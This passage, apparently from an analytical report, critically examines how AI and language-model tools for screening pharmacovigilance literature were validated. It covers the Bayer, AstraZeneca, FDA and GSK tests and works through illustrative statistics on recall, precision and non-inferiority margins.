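Even with complete disclosure, the buyer has only measurements that the seller made on its own articles. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2024) states in a draft model card for health care that the card does not replace evaluation by an independent body. It recommends that developers issue a new version of the card, tied to the software's revision number, when the intended use, main performance figures or model structure change, or when someone discovers a new risk. Otherwise, an old card may describe software that the company no longer runs. Pharma Focus Europe's *Why AI Is Changing What Good Validation Looks Like* draws a similar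 warning from the CIOMS guidance and adds that a narrow test set is most likely to miss a weakness when the events of interest are rare.

A buyer can also test the filter on articles that its own reviewers have already screened, preferably ones published after the filter's training data. An archive like Bayer's, with more than 21,000 relevant articles, would give a precise estimate of recall, though the reviewers' past mistakes could bias it. The company could then use the archive to set the threshold for its own products.

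### Claims since the study

No independent evaluation of Biologit's filter appears to have come out since 2021, and no customer seems to have published its own results. The later figures come from marketing, such as a listing on SourceForge, a software directory, that credits Biologit's platform, MLM-AI, with "up to 70% productivity gains" but cites no study. A filter that removes 55% of irrelevant articles at 99% recall cannot cut reading by 70%. If "productivity" refers to reading, the additional gain would have to come from the platform's other features, a newer model or a lower recall target.

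In a press release, Biologit (2025) announced a related service for local journals that the large databases do not index. The company says the service is 15 times faster than traditional searches and considerably more accurate, and that one of the ten largest drug companies already uses it. Speed does not measure how many relevant articles a search finds. A company that large probably handles enough relevant articles to measure recall well if it has people screen some of the same journals without the software.

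## AstraZeneca's parallel test of software against reviewers

AstraZeneca tested its screening software on new articles as they came in, while its safety teams screened articles by hand. *Validation of a Natural Language Machine Learning Model for Safety Literature Surveillance* (Park, Djelassi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software's recall was comparable to that of the teams. The company accepted the software only for products where the test had shown it to be non-inferior, meaning that any shortfall against manual screening was within a set margin.

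The task was triage, or deciding which of thousands of potentially interesting articles a safety team should review. Park and colleagues made recall their main measure because they saw a missed safety signal as the biggest risk. They considered the overall risk fairly low, since few signals come from the literature. A model that finds articles useful for detecting signals may do worse at finding individual reportable cases.

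The paper's public abstract does not give the recall figures, the margin, the number of articles or the number of products that passed, and the full text is behind a paywall. "Comparable" could therefore mean that the software and the reviewers both found 95% of the relevant articles or that both found 75%. All eight authors worked for AstraZeneca, which funded the study. Outsiders cannot rerun the model because it depends on commercial services and proprietary code. The team presented the work to an FDA working group on artificial intelligence and received feedback, which is not the same as approval.

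The software used deep learning, meaning a neural network with many layers. The paper cites RoBERTa and Longformer, both related to the BERT model that Bayer tried, so the software probably belongs to that family.

### What screening in parallel can reveal

Bayer's test treated its reviewers' past decisions as correct, so the software could at best equal them. In a parallel test, people and software screen the same new articles separately, and each can find articles the other missed. Someone then examines the disagreements, preferably without knowing which side flagged which article, and the relevant articles count in measuring both sides' recall. An adverse event that only the software noticed therefore counts as a miss by the reviewers rather than a false alarm by the software. AstraZeneca must have had some reference standard beyond the teams' own decisions to measure their recall, but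 the abstract does not describe it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance*, the CIOMS report, suggests examining the items that two methods classify differently to understand where the new method improves on the old one. If most of the software's extra finds were duplicates or borderline cases, for example, an advantage in recall would matter little.

A prospective test also runs the software under working conditions. Even the most recent records in an archive may not reproduce these conditions, because they may include indexing terms that were added after a reviewer had to decide.

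The test may change how the human reviewers work. Park and colleagues cite a review of the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is studying them. Reviewers who know they are competing with software may read more carefully than usual, which would make the test harder for the software to pass. They also need to work without seeing the software's answers, because those answers could influence their own.

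### How a non-inferiority test works

An ordinary statistical test asks whether two recall figures differ. If it finds no clear difference, the reason may be that the two sides are equally good or that the test was too small to tell. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the software. The company first decides how much recall it could accept losing, then checks whether the data rule out a larger loss. The software passes if:

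(software's recall − reviewers' recall) − 1.96 × standard error > −margin

The left-hand side is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference. For a simple calculation that treats the two recall figures as coming from separate samples, each with n relevant articles:

standard error = √[software's recall × (1 − software's recall) ÷ n + reviewers' recall × (1 − reviewers' recall) ÷ n]

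In an invented example, a product has 20 relevant articles and the margin is 10 percentage points. The software and the reviewers each find 19 articles, or 95%, so the observed difference is zero. The standard error is 6.9 points, and the lower end of the interval is −13.5 points. The software fails because the data are compatible with its recall being 13 points lower than the reviewers'. If there are 40 relevant articles and the software and the reviewers each find 38, recall is still 95%, but the standard error falls to 4.9 points and the lower end rises to −9.6 points, so the software just passes.

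That pass is fragile, because if the software had missed one more of the 40 articles, the lower end would have been about −13 and it would have failed. The formula also makes passing too easy when the numbers are small. With a more cautious method, the original result has a lower end of about −12, so even 40 articles would not be enough, although 60 would.

Smaller margins need many more relevant articles. These illustrative figures use the simple formula, with both sides at 95% recall and 2% of retrieved articles relevant:

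| Margin | Relevant articles needed | Articles to screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 37 | about 1,900 |
| 5 points | 146 | about 7,300 |
| 2 points | 913 | about 46,000 |

A product that yields 20 relevant articles a year would need almost two years of parallel screening to pass even the 10-point margin. Under AstraZeneca's rule, products with a large literature, most of them probably older or widely used medicines, can therefore pass sooner, regardless of the software's real quality. A newly launched drug would tend to stay with human reviewers, which seems appropriate because its rare reactions may not have been described yet.

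Combining products would be quicker but could hide a serious failure. Suppose the 200 relevant articles in the invented collection of 10,000 come from ten products, 20 for each. Reviewers find 95% for every product. The software also finds 95% for nine products, but only ten of the 20 articles for the tenth. Its overall recall is 90.5%, and the lower end of the interval for the difference is −9.6 points, so it still passes a 10-point margin.

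Testing each product separately also gives the software more chances to pass by luck. If it were really 10 points worse than the reviewers on each of 20 products, it would have about a 40% chance of passing on at least one. Park and colleagues cite a paper on Bonferroni's correction, a common remedy that requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. With 20 products, the correction would raise the number of relevant articles needed for each product from 37 to 87.

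In a parallel test, both sides usually screen the same articles, so a better calculation uses only the articles on which they disagree. When both sides find the same number:

standard error = √(relevant articles that only one side found) ÷ n

In the example with 40 relevant articles, the software and the reviewers each missed two. If they missed different articles, there are four disagreements and the lower end of the interval is −9.8 points. If they missed one article in common, there are two disagreements and the lower end rises to −6.9 points. The software therefore passes more easily when it misses the same articles as the reviewers.

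### Articles that both sides miss

An article that the reviewers and the software both reject causes no disagreement, so nobody looks at it again. The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many such articles are relevant:

estimated total = (found by reviewers × found by software) ÷ found by both

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. In the invented collection, suppose the reviewers find 180 relevant articles, the software finds 171, and 162 are on both lists. The software has then found 90% of the reviewers' articles (162 of 180). If it has also found 90% of all relevant articles, the total is 180 × 171 ÷ 162 = 190. The two lists together contain 189 different articles, so by this estimate one relevant article is missing from both.

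In this illustration, the collection actually contains 200 relevant articles, 11 of which neither the reviewers nor the software found. Ten of those 11 mention the side effect only in the full text, so they could not be recognised from the title and abstract. These ten do not affect any of the three counts, so the formula cannot account for them. Measured against the 189 known articles, recall appears to be 95% for the reviewers and 90% for the software, but measured against all 200 it is 90% and about 86%.

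The estimate can be too low even if no article is impossible for both reviewers and software to find. If some articles are harder for both, the two lists overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimate because the formula divides by the overlap. The estimate can also be too high if reviewers and software are good at finding different kinds of article, but that is less likely when the software was trained on people's decisions. Park and colleagues mention the abundance of process data available for training, which suggests that AstraZeneca's model was trained on earlier decisions by teams like those it was compared with.

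Another reason to expect software and reviewers to miss the same articles is that both seem to have trouble with uninformative abstracts. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, a review of research on systematic reviews, found only three relevant studies. Two of them listed uninformative abstracts as a feature of the articles that human screeners wrongly excluded, though the review rated both studies as having a high risk of bias. Bayer's software also had trouble with such abstracts.

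Checking the jointly rejected articles directly takes a lot of reading. If there were 8,800 of them and 11 were relevant, reviewers would have to read about 2,100 in full text for a 95% chance of including at least one relevant article. For substances that EMA monitors, a company could do less work by comparing its rejections with the agency's posted screening results. This would reveal individual lapses, but EMA's contractor also starts from titles and abstracts and could overlook some of the same articles.

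### How much people miss without software

The value of software that matches human reviewers depends on how good the reviewers are, and there is little direct evidence of this from drug safety. *LiSA* describes a deep learning tool for finding serious adverse drug events in the literature. A medical reviewer using it retrieved 2.5 times as many relevant documents as with a semi-manual keyword search of PubMed, so the keyword search found at most 40% of the relevant documents. But either the search or the reader could have missed the rest, whereas AstraZeneca's teams were sorting articles that a search had already retrieved. The comparison also comes from the tool's developers.

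People who assess adverse reactions often disagree as well. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six assessors independently judged whether the reactions in 50 case reports could have been avoided. Each pair of assessors agreed on between 52% and 90% of the reports. Their overall kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.31. Avoidability is harder to judge than relevance, so literature screeners probably agree more often.

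Most other evidence comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find every study on a particular question. These figures are only a rough guide to drug safety:

- In an online randomised trial, 280 people made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. Single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies. Pairs missed 3%, according to the review of falsely excluded studies.
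- Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, examined earlier comparisons of one screener with two. The median share of studies that single screeners missed was 5%, but the range was 0% to 58%.
- *Paper 2: Performing rapid reviews* cites a study in which experienced screeners missed 3% and less experienced ones 6%.
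- In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, an additional researcher had to settle 22 disagreements between human reviewers in a set of 160 abstracts.

In the randomised trial, pairs of reviewers reportedly missed 3% of studies. If two reviewers each missed 13% independently, both would miss fewer than 2%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it would also fit with reviewers tending to miss the same studies.

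*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger figure, an error rate of 10.76% across 25 reviews by one American centre, covering 139,467 citations. This is easily mistaken for a miss rate, but it also counts every abstract that a screener passed and the team rejected after reading the full text, which is often reasonable caution. Only 5.48% of the citations ended up in the reviews, and at least one of the two screeners must have passed each of these. False exclusions can therefore account for at most about 2.7% of all decisions, or a quarter of the errors. The rest were false inclusions. Like AstraZeneca's test, the analysis could not count studies that both screeners wrongly excluded.

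None of these figures can substitute for the recall of AstraZeneca's teams, and their spread suggests that a single average would hide large differences between groups of reviewers.

### Whether matching reviewers is enough

Wang and colleagues argue that software with error rates similar to people's may be adequate, because no reviewer is perfect either. This is reasonable up to a point, since if a company's manual process is acceptable, it is hard to explain why an equally good automated one would not be. Wang's co-authors include staff of Evidence Partners, which sells the screening software that the centre used, so the argument also suits a commercial interest. The team proposes pairing the software with a human screener, which is much safer than using it alone.

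In the invented parallel test, the company finds 189 relevant articles while both the reviewers and the software are screening. If it then relies on the software alone, it finds 171, which is nine fewer than under the old manual process and 18 fewer than during the test. A company that kept one human screener alongside the software would still find the extra articles, but it would save labour only if the old process used two screeners.

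Software and reviewers with equal recall can also make different kinds of error. A tired reviewer may miss one article and catch a similar one the next day, while software tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose that three articles describe the same new reaction and that reviewers miss 5% of articles at random. The chance that they miss all three is one in 8,000. Software that also misses 5%, but always misses articles written in a certain way, could miss all three if they were written that way. This makes the software's misses more dangerous than its recall suggests, because several similar reports may together reveal a safety problem. Human errors are not purely random, so the contrast is less extreme in practice, but a company should check which articles the software misses as well as how many.

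The margin needs a justification beyond the statistics, because a 10-point margin could allow the loss of one relevant article in ten. Small losses can also accumulate if each new version only has to be non-inferior to the last, a problem statisticians call biocreep. Three updates that each reduce recall by four points would take it from 95% to 83%, although each could pass a five-point margin in a large enough test. Comparing each version with the original manual process would prevent this, but only while the company still has reviewers doing that process. A fixed minimum recall is easier to maintain, and it also protects against using poor reviewers as the standard.

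If software cannot match human performance, CIOMS recommends keeping at least one manual step, with a person in full control of the final output. Even when software exceeds human performance, CIOMS recommends monitoring it after deployment in case its performance declines. AstraZeneca's product-by-product acceptance is consistent with the first recommendation if the products that failed stayed with the manual teams.

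Monitoring is limited by the same shortage of relevant articles as the original test. If reviewers kept screening a random tenth of the invented collection, they would cover about 20 relevant articles. If the software's recall fell from 95% to 85%, its expected misses among those 20 would rise from one to three. But software with recall still at 95% would miss three or more in about one such sample in 13.

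## The FDA test of early language models and its false alarms

Bayer trained its classifier on more than 100,000 labelled articles, but a large language model can start from a written instruction, called a prompt, and a handful of examples. In *Assessing the performance of large language models in literature screening for pharmacovigilance*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how well this worked with the models of 2023. The team, from the FDA and Kaohsiung Medical University in Taiwan, wanted a tool that could switch tasks, because a BERT model built to find articles on liver injury does poorly on heart damage unless developers retrain it.

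In the FDA test's main result, the software had a recall of 97% and a specificity of 67%, meaning it found nearly all the relevant abstracts but also flagged a third of the irrelevant ones. These scores are now mostly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. The experiments on prompt wording are more useful today, because companies still have to write prompts.

### Chlorine abstracts and five examples

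The abstracts were about chlorine, not a marketed drug. Experts had labelled them for an earlier project as relevant or irrelevant to chlorine safety. A drug company's reviewers have a different task, which the study did not test. They may need to find any harmful event in a patient who took one particular product.

Li and colleagues set aside 30 abstracts as examples, half of them relevant, and drew two test sets from the same collection. The smaller had 20 relevant and 20 irrelevant abstracts, and the larger had 40 relevant and 160 irrelevant. The published scores are for two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These two models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and four human experts wrote explanations of why each example was relevant or irrelevant. The model sorting the abstracts received some background, the examples with their labels and explanations, and then a question about each new abstract. The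 team repeated the test ten times with different combinations of examples.

GPT-3.5 achieved the 97% recall on the larger set, with five examples explained by Claude 2. That is about 39 of the 40 relevant abstracts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to almost 100%. The test was therefore too small to distinguish a model that misses one relevant abstract in eight from one that misses hardly any.

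Adding explanations to the labelled examples improved scores only slightly, and the human experts' explanations gave more variable results than the models' explanations did.

### What a change of wording did

The team published results for five of the many prompts they tried, all on the smaller set:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 recall | GPT-3.5 specificity | GPT-4 recall | GPT-4 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
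| 1 | 95% | 45% | 95% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 90% | 65% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 65% | 90% | 65% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 65% | 60% | 85% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 55% | 80% | 70% |

Each abstract in this set is worth five percentage points. A score such as 97.5% is possible only because the table combines several runs.

Prompt 5 is prompt 4 with "toxicity" changed to "safety" and the word "gas" removed. With GPT-4, this small edit raised recall from 60% to 80% and lowered specificity from 85% to 70%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model accepted more abstracts because "safety" is the broader term. With GPT-3.5, recall rose and specificity fell by ten percentage points each.

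The edit had much the same effect as lowering a classifier's threshold, but a threshold is easier to control. A model that answers only "relevant" or "irrelevant" gives no scores for setting a threshold, and nobody can predict how far a new word will shift its answers. A prompt that suits one model also may not suit another. Prompt 3 gave GPT-3.5 its best results, but GPT-4 found fewer relevant abstracts with it than with prompt 1.

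Some of these differences may be due to chance. The gain from 60% to 80% is only four abstracts. If prompt 5 found the same 12 as prompt 4 plus four more, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about one time in eight. Other effects were too large to attribute to chance. When the team asked GPT-3.5 whether an abstract "reports the safety of chlorine or chlorine base compounds", recall fell as low as 20%, while specificity was 95%. Perhaps the model took the question literally and rejected abstracts that reported harm.

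The model called many more abstracts relevant when asked to put the label in square brackets. Giving it only relevant examples, or only irrelevant ones, lowered recall and raised specificity.

When a company edits its prompt to add a product or clarify a rule, it has a new screening tool, so the old recall figure may no longer apply. A retest must include enough relevant articles to detect a drop in recall, and 20 are too few.

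The team also chose prompt 3 for the main analysis because it did best on the smaller set, so its score there is biased upward. If five prompts all had a true recall of 90% and made their errors independently, at least one would score 95% or more on 20 relevant abstracts about 92% of the time. Real prompts tend to fail on the same abstracts, so the effect would be smaller. The CIOMS report, *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance*, advises developers to settle all such choices before first opening the test set. The larger set is a better guide because it shared no abstracts with the smaller one, and recall held up on it. But it also came from the chlorine collection, so it can't show whether the prompt would work on another subject.

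### What 93% reproducibility means

Li and colleagues measured reproducibility as the share of abstracts that got the same label in two runs. It was 93% on the larger set, so two runs typically disagreed on about 14 of its 200 abstracts. At that rate, about 700 of the 10,000 articles in the invented collection would change label between runs.

Each run gave the model different examples, so the figure mainly reflects how much the choice of examples matters. When the team gave GPT-3.5 no examples, the input was identical in all ten runs, and so were the answers. Other models or settings may not be as consistent. CIOMS notes that generative models typically give different outputs for the same prompt, and that users of a proprietary model may be unable to prevent this.

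When relevant articles are rare, a model can also have high overall reproducibility but be seriously unstable on those articles. If a model reversed its decision on all 200 relevant articles in the invented collection but on none of the others, its reproducibility would still be 98%. A company should therefore measure agreement separately for relevant articles.

An answer that stays the same across runs can still be wrong. GPT-3.5 flagged four irrelevant abstracts in every run, including one on small doses of chlorine as a treatment for dysentery and one on chlorine compounds in sediment. Taking a majority vote across several runs would not correct such errors.

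Many later studies report less detail than the FDA test. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies and found that missing prompts, unstated model versions and single runs limited reproducibility. A supplier can also update a model without announcing it, which could change screening results even if the prompt stays the same.

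### From 75% precision to under 6%

On the smaller test set, about three in four of the abstracts that GPT-3.5 flagged were relevant. In most drug safety searches the share would be far lower, even if the model performed just as well. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision separates the effect of the model from that of the collection:

relevant flagged ÷ irrelevant flagged = [recall ÷ (1 − specificity)] × [relevant retrieved ÷ irrelevant retrieved]

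The first bracket describes the model and its prompt. With the headline figures it is 0.97 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.9, so the ratio of relevant to irrelevant articles is about 2.9 times as high among the flagged articles as in the original collection. The second bracket depends only on the collection. If half the articles are relevant, it is 1, and the flagged articles include about 2.9 relevant ones for each irrelevant one. If one in fifty is relevant, it is 1 ÷ 49, and they include only about 0.06 relevant ones for each irrelevant one.

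For 10,000 retrieved articles, the same recall and specificity give these illustrative results:

| Share of articles that are relevant | Relevant articles flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the smaller test set) | 4,850 | 1,650 | 75% |
| 20% (as in the larger test set) | 1,940 | 2,640 | 42% |
| 2% (the invented collection) | 194 | 3,234 | 5.7% |

In the invented collection, reviewers would read 3,428 articles to find 194 relevant ones, or about 17 false alarms for each relevant article. That would still cut their reading by 66%, but they would miss six relevant articles. Specificity would have to reach 98% for half the flagged articles to be relevant.

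Biologit's filter would leave 4,608 articles to review and miss two relevant ones. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, lowering the filter's target to 97% recall would raise its specificity to about 72%, slightly higher than GPT-3.5's 67%. The two tests used different articles, so these figures can't establish which model is better, but they provide no evidence that GPT-3.5 sorted more accurately than an older classifier. GPT-3.5's advantage was that it needed few labelled examples.

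Li and colleagues argue that moderate specificity is tolerable because most retrieved articles are irrelevant. In their example, 15% of 10,000 abstracts are relevant, and a model with 70% specificity removes 5,950 of the 8,500 irrelevant ones. They don't count the 75 relevant abstracts that the model would also discard at the 95% recall they mention alongside the example.

The same effect occurred in a test on hospital records. The review *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* cites this test, in which a language model had a recall of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, but a precision of only about 15%. These figures imply that only about 1% of the records were relevant.

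Confusing the false-positive rate with the false discovery rate can obscure the problem. The first is the share of irrelevant articles that the software flags, and the second is the share of flagged articles that are irrelevant. For GPT-3.5 in the invented collection, the false-positive rate is 33% and the false discovery rate is 94%. Kim and colleagues recommend that studies report prevalence and the expected number of false alerts along with recall, specificity and precision.

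### Why researchers add relevant articles to test sets

If one article in fifty is relevant, a researcher has to label about 2,000 random articles to find 40 relevant ones. Li and colleagues had 40 in a set of only 200 because they enriched the test set by adding relevant articles. Enrichment is a sensible way to reduce labelling when the aim is to measure recall, but it inflates precision. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) lists an unrealistic balance between the two classes among the main pitfalls in testing systems that detect rare events.

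A company can correct for this by putting its own prevalence into the formula. The correction assumes that recall and the false-positive rate will be the same for the company's articles as they were in the test. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), which uses futures prices to study datasets built by automatic detectors, makes the same assumption about new collections. The assumption holds only if the company's articles are about as hard to classify as those in the test. Irrelevant articles about a cancer drug, which are full of symptoms and deaths, may be much harder to classify than irrelevant articles about chlorine.

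Norén and colleagues also warn about test sets that lack difficult relevant cases, a problem that adjusting the prevalence figure cannot correct. It can arise from how researchers search for additional relevant articles. Suppose 150 of the 200 relevant articles in the invented collection contain an obvious phrase such as "adverse reaction" and 50 do not. The software finds 99% of the first group and 70% of the second. If researchers fill the test set by searching for the phrase, measured recall is 99%, but recall for the whole collection is about 92%.

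Li and colleagues avoided that bias by drawing their abstracts at random from a labelled collection. But they kept only abstracts of 200 to 300 words, so the 97% figure does not cover very short abstracts or letters with no abstract.

*Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance* suggests measuring precision directly by running the software on a random sample of real material and having people check everything it flags. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, used a similar method for software that looks for duplicate safety reports. They checked random selections of the pairs it had flagged and found a precision of 92% for vaccines but only 54% for medicines. Measuring recall required separate labelled test sets, and the results for medicines ranged from 40% to 86% depending on the set. A company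 that tested its software on only one of those sets could have badly misjudged how much it missed.

In the invented collection, checking 300 of the 3,428 flagged articles would find about 17 relevant ones, which would put precision between roughly 4% and 9%. The check would miss the six relevant articles that the software discarded. If the company changed the prompt, it would have to check a new sample, because the software would flag different articles.

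### Newer models and the shortage of studies

Kim and colleagues searched for studies published from January 2022 to 30 March 2026. Only four of their 83 studies were core empirical studies of literature screening and retrieval, and one of the four was the FDA test. Another used GPT-4 to turn questions in ordinary language into database queries, not to sort articles. Its accuracy rose from 8.3% to 78.3% when the model also received a document explaining the business context. At most three of the four core studies therefore tested how well a model chooses which articles a safety team should read.

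Two reviewers independently rated all 83 studies in the wider set. One judged the design of the evaluation to be at high risk of bias in 58 studies, and the other in 63. Kim and colleagues conclude that language models may be useful for a first pass, with experts removing the false alarms.

Company tests from 2026 more closely resemble a safety department's work. *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, in DIA Global Forum, describes GSK's test of a commercial language model on 89 publications. In *FROM TEXT TO SIGNAL*, Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues tested Evidence Prime's language-model agents on finding valid case reports.

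Newer models have done much better on screening tasks outside drug safety. In November 2026, *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* reported balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, for seven models on three scientific screening tasks. All seven scored above 0.90, and the best reached 0.96 to 0.98. GPT-3.5's main result on chlorine converts to a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

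A model with 97% recall and 97% specificity would raise 294 false alarms in the invented collection, compared with GPT-3.5's 3,234, and its precision would be about 40%. But a balanced accuracy of 0.97 could also come from 99% recall and 95% specificity, with two missed articles and 490 false alarms, or from 95% recall and 99% specificity, with ten missed articles and 98 false alarms. A safety department would need to see recall and specificity separately to choose between such models.

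## GSK's test of a language model on 89 publications

In August 2026, the British drug company GSK reported that a commercial language model had classified every article in a test correctly. Michael Glaser and three colleagues describe the test in a short article in DIA Global Forum. They gave the model 89 publications that a literature specialist had already assessed by hand, and used a separate prompt for each of five questions.

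Three of the questions required a classification: whether the abstract contained a reportable adverse event, whether it contained information about pregnancy, and whether the full text contained a potential safety signal. Human reviewers make the same decisions in ordinary screening. Twenty-five abstracts contained an adverse event, seven full texts contained pregnancy information, and 29 contained a potential safety signal. The model made no mistakes on these questions.

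The other two questions asked for summaries that included all the clinical information relevant to safety. All 89 summaries of abstracts were right, as were 84 of the 89 summaries of full texts (94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 98%). The five errors came from complex tables. If only 20 of the 89 articles had complex tables, for example, the model would have failed on a quarter of those. Such errors matter for safety because trial papers usually list side effects in tables, and someone who reads the summary instead of the article can't notice a missing row. The team also gave the model only text, so it could not use tables or figures that appeared as images.

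### What a perfect score can prove

If a model's true recall is p and its errors are independent, the chance that it finds all n relevant articles in a test is p multiplied by itself n times. A model that finds 95% of adverse-event abstracts would therefore find all 25 in such a test 28% of the time. The lower limit for recall is the value of p at which a perfect score becomes too unlikely to be credible. A two-sided 95% interval puts that point at a chance of 2.5%, which gives:

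lowest plausible recall = 0.025^(1/n)

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives this formula for the "exact" interval. Some regulators require this interval because it covers the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, though this makes it wider. For seven out of seven, the exact lower limit is 59%, compared with 65% from a common approximate method.

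Applied to GSK's results, the exact formula gives these limits:

| Question | Relevant articles, all found | Recall could be as low as | Irrelevant articles, all set aside | Specificity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable adverse event | 25 | 86% | 64 | 94% |
| Pregnancy information | 7 | 59% | 82 | 96% |
| Potential safety signal | 29 | 88% | 60 | 94% |

The lower limit on recall for pregnancy may be too high. Glaser and colleagues asked the model about pregnancy information in the abstract, but their count of seven is based on full texts. If only four of the abstracts mentioned pregnancy, the lower limit would be 40%.

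The adverse-event result is compatible with the model missing anywhere from 0 to 27 of the 200 relevant articles in the hypothetical collection of 10,000. It is also compatible with anywhere from 0 to about 550 false alarms.

A company that wants to show recall of at least 99% needs only a lower limit, so it can use a one-sided calculation, with 0.05 in place of 0.025. The test then requires 299 relevant articles with no misses. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a shortcut for surgeons who have had no complications in a series of operations. After n cases without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 ÷ n, provided n is above 30. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without a failure.

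Even a model with a true recall of 99.5% would find all 299 articles, and so pass such a test, only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow one miss if it includes 473 relevant articles, or two if it includes 628. If 2% of retrieved articles are relevant, even the test with 299 relevant articles requires labelling about 15,000.

### Prompts, labels and the choice of articles

These limits assume that the 89 articles were a random sample of those the model would later screen. Glaser and colleagues say the articles were publicly available but do not explain how they were chosen. Adverse events appeared in 28% of the abstracts, compared with 17% of the articles in Bayer's archive, so the team may have added relevant articles. If the team chose clear examples, recall in ordinary use could fall below the limits in the table.

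The limits also assume that the test publications had no influence on the prompts. The team developed its own prompts, and the article does not mention using a separate set of publications to do so. Suppose the first version of the adverse-event prompt missed two of the 25 abstracts. A developer could read those two, add a sentence to the prompt that covers them, and run the test again. The score would rise from 92% to 100%, although recall on new articles might barely change. The article neither shows that this happened nor rules it out. Keeping half the publications for a final test would have avoided the problem, but that test would have had only 12 or 13 adverse-event abstracts, and a perfect score on 13 has a lower limit of 75%.

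The model's perfect agreement with a human specialist is also slightly surprising, because the three classification questions required 267 decisions in all. If the specialist had a 1% chance of error on each decision and the model was always right, the two would have agreed on all 267 only about 7% of the time. Two specialists could also easily disagree about whether an article contains a potential signal, which is a matter of judgement. Perhaps the articles were easy to classify, or the specialist was unusually careful.

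Another possibility is that the team settled doubtful cases after seeing the model's answers. Glaser and colleagues write that they reviewed the responses for accuracy and completeness, but they don't say who did this or whether that person knew the specialist's decision. A reviewer who checks whether the model's answer is acceptable will probably pass more answers than one who first decides what the answer should be.

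The article does not name the model or its version, print the prompts, or state how many times the team ran them, so outsiders can't repeat the test. In the FDA test, small changes in prompt wording changed recall, so a company that wrote its own prompts for the same five questions could get quite different results.

### Thirty minutes of machine time

Glaser and colleagues estimate that a person would need about 10 minutes to review each article, or 890 minutes for all 89. The model answered all five prompts for every article in 30 minutes. They call this a "theoretical" reduction in processing time of about 97%.

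The 97% reduction compares an estimate of human work with 30 minutes of measured computer time, which included no human checking, so it does not measure the labour saved. If nobody checked the answers, staff would spend no time screening these articles, a reduction of 100%. Running the requests in parallel might cut the 30 minutes to three without saving staff any more work.

Suppose instead that a person checks the model's answers for every article, at three minutes an article. Checking takes 267 minutes, or 297 with the machine's 30, and the saving falls to about two thirds. In general:

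saving = 1 − (machine minutes + articles × minutes per check) ÷ (articles × minutes per manual review)

The result depends as much on the estimate for manual review as on the time for each check. These figures are illustrative, except for the 97%:

| Minutes per check | Total minutes for 89 articles | Saving if manual review takes 10 minutes | Saving if manual review takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
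| 0 | 30 | 97% | 93% |
| 1 | 119 | 87% | 73% |
| 3 | 297 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 475 | 47% | none (7% longer) |

Ten minutes may be realistic for reading a full text and summarising it, but it seems long for deciding whether an abstract mentions an adverse event. Clarivate, which supplies screening software to GSK, reports in its web article *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance* that GSK has to review thousands of abstracts a day. At 10 minutes each, 2,000 abstracts would take about 42 people a full eight-hour day.

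How long a check takes depends on what the reviewer has to read. Three minutes may be enough to compare a yes-or-no answer with an abstract, but is unlikely to be enough to find a table row missing from the summary of a long trial paper, which is the kind of error the model made. A full account of reviewers' hours would also have to include maintaining and retesting the software.

### GSK's earlier trial of ranking software

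Glaser was also the first author of a 2021 poster on using language software to find ICSRs in the literature. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE) lists it in its conference programme, *ICPE 2021 All Access* (2021). The figures here come from Clarivate's web article about its own product.

The software, DialogML, scores each abstract by how likely it is to contain a valid ICSR and shows reviewers the highest-scoring abstracts first. In the trial, the top 33% of the list contained 99% of the valid reports, and the top 65% contained all of them. If the same percentages held for the invented collection, reviewers would find 198 of the 200 relevant articles in the first 3,300. They would then have to read another 3,200 to find the last two.

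Clarivate's article does not give the number of abstracts or valid reports, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the 99%. GSK's labelled abstracts were used to train and test the software, and the article does not state whether Clarivate kept the training and test abstracts separate. The 33% and 65% cut-offs also appear to come from the test results, so in a new set of articles, some valid reports might rank below them.

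Clarivate also reports that ranking would cut the average time each article waits for a reviewer from 4.5 hours to 1.2. Reordering alone can't lower the average across all articles, because moving one forward moves others back. The figure makes sense if it covers only articles with valid reports, or if reviewers skip or skim the bottom of the list. ProQuest's product page for the same software, *Drug Safety Triager*, advertises that teams can find ICSRs "5x faster", but neither figure measures how much less reviewers would read.

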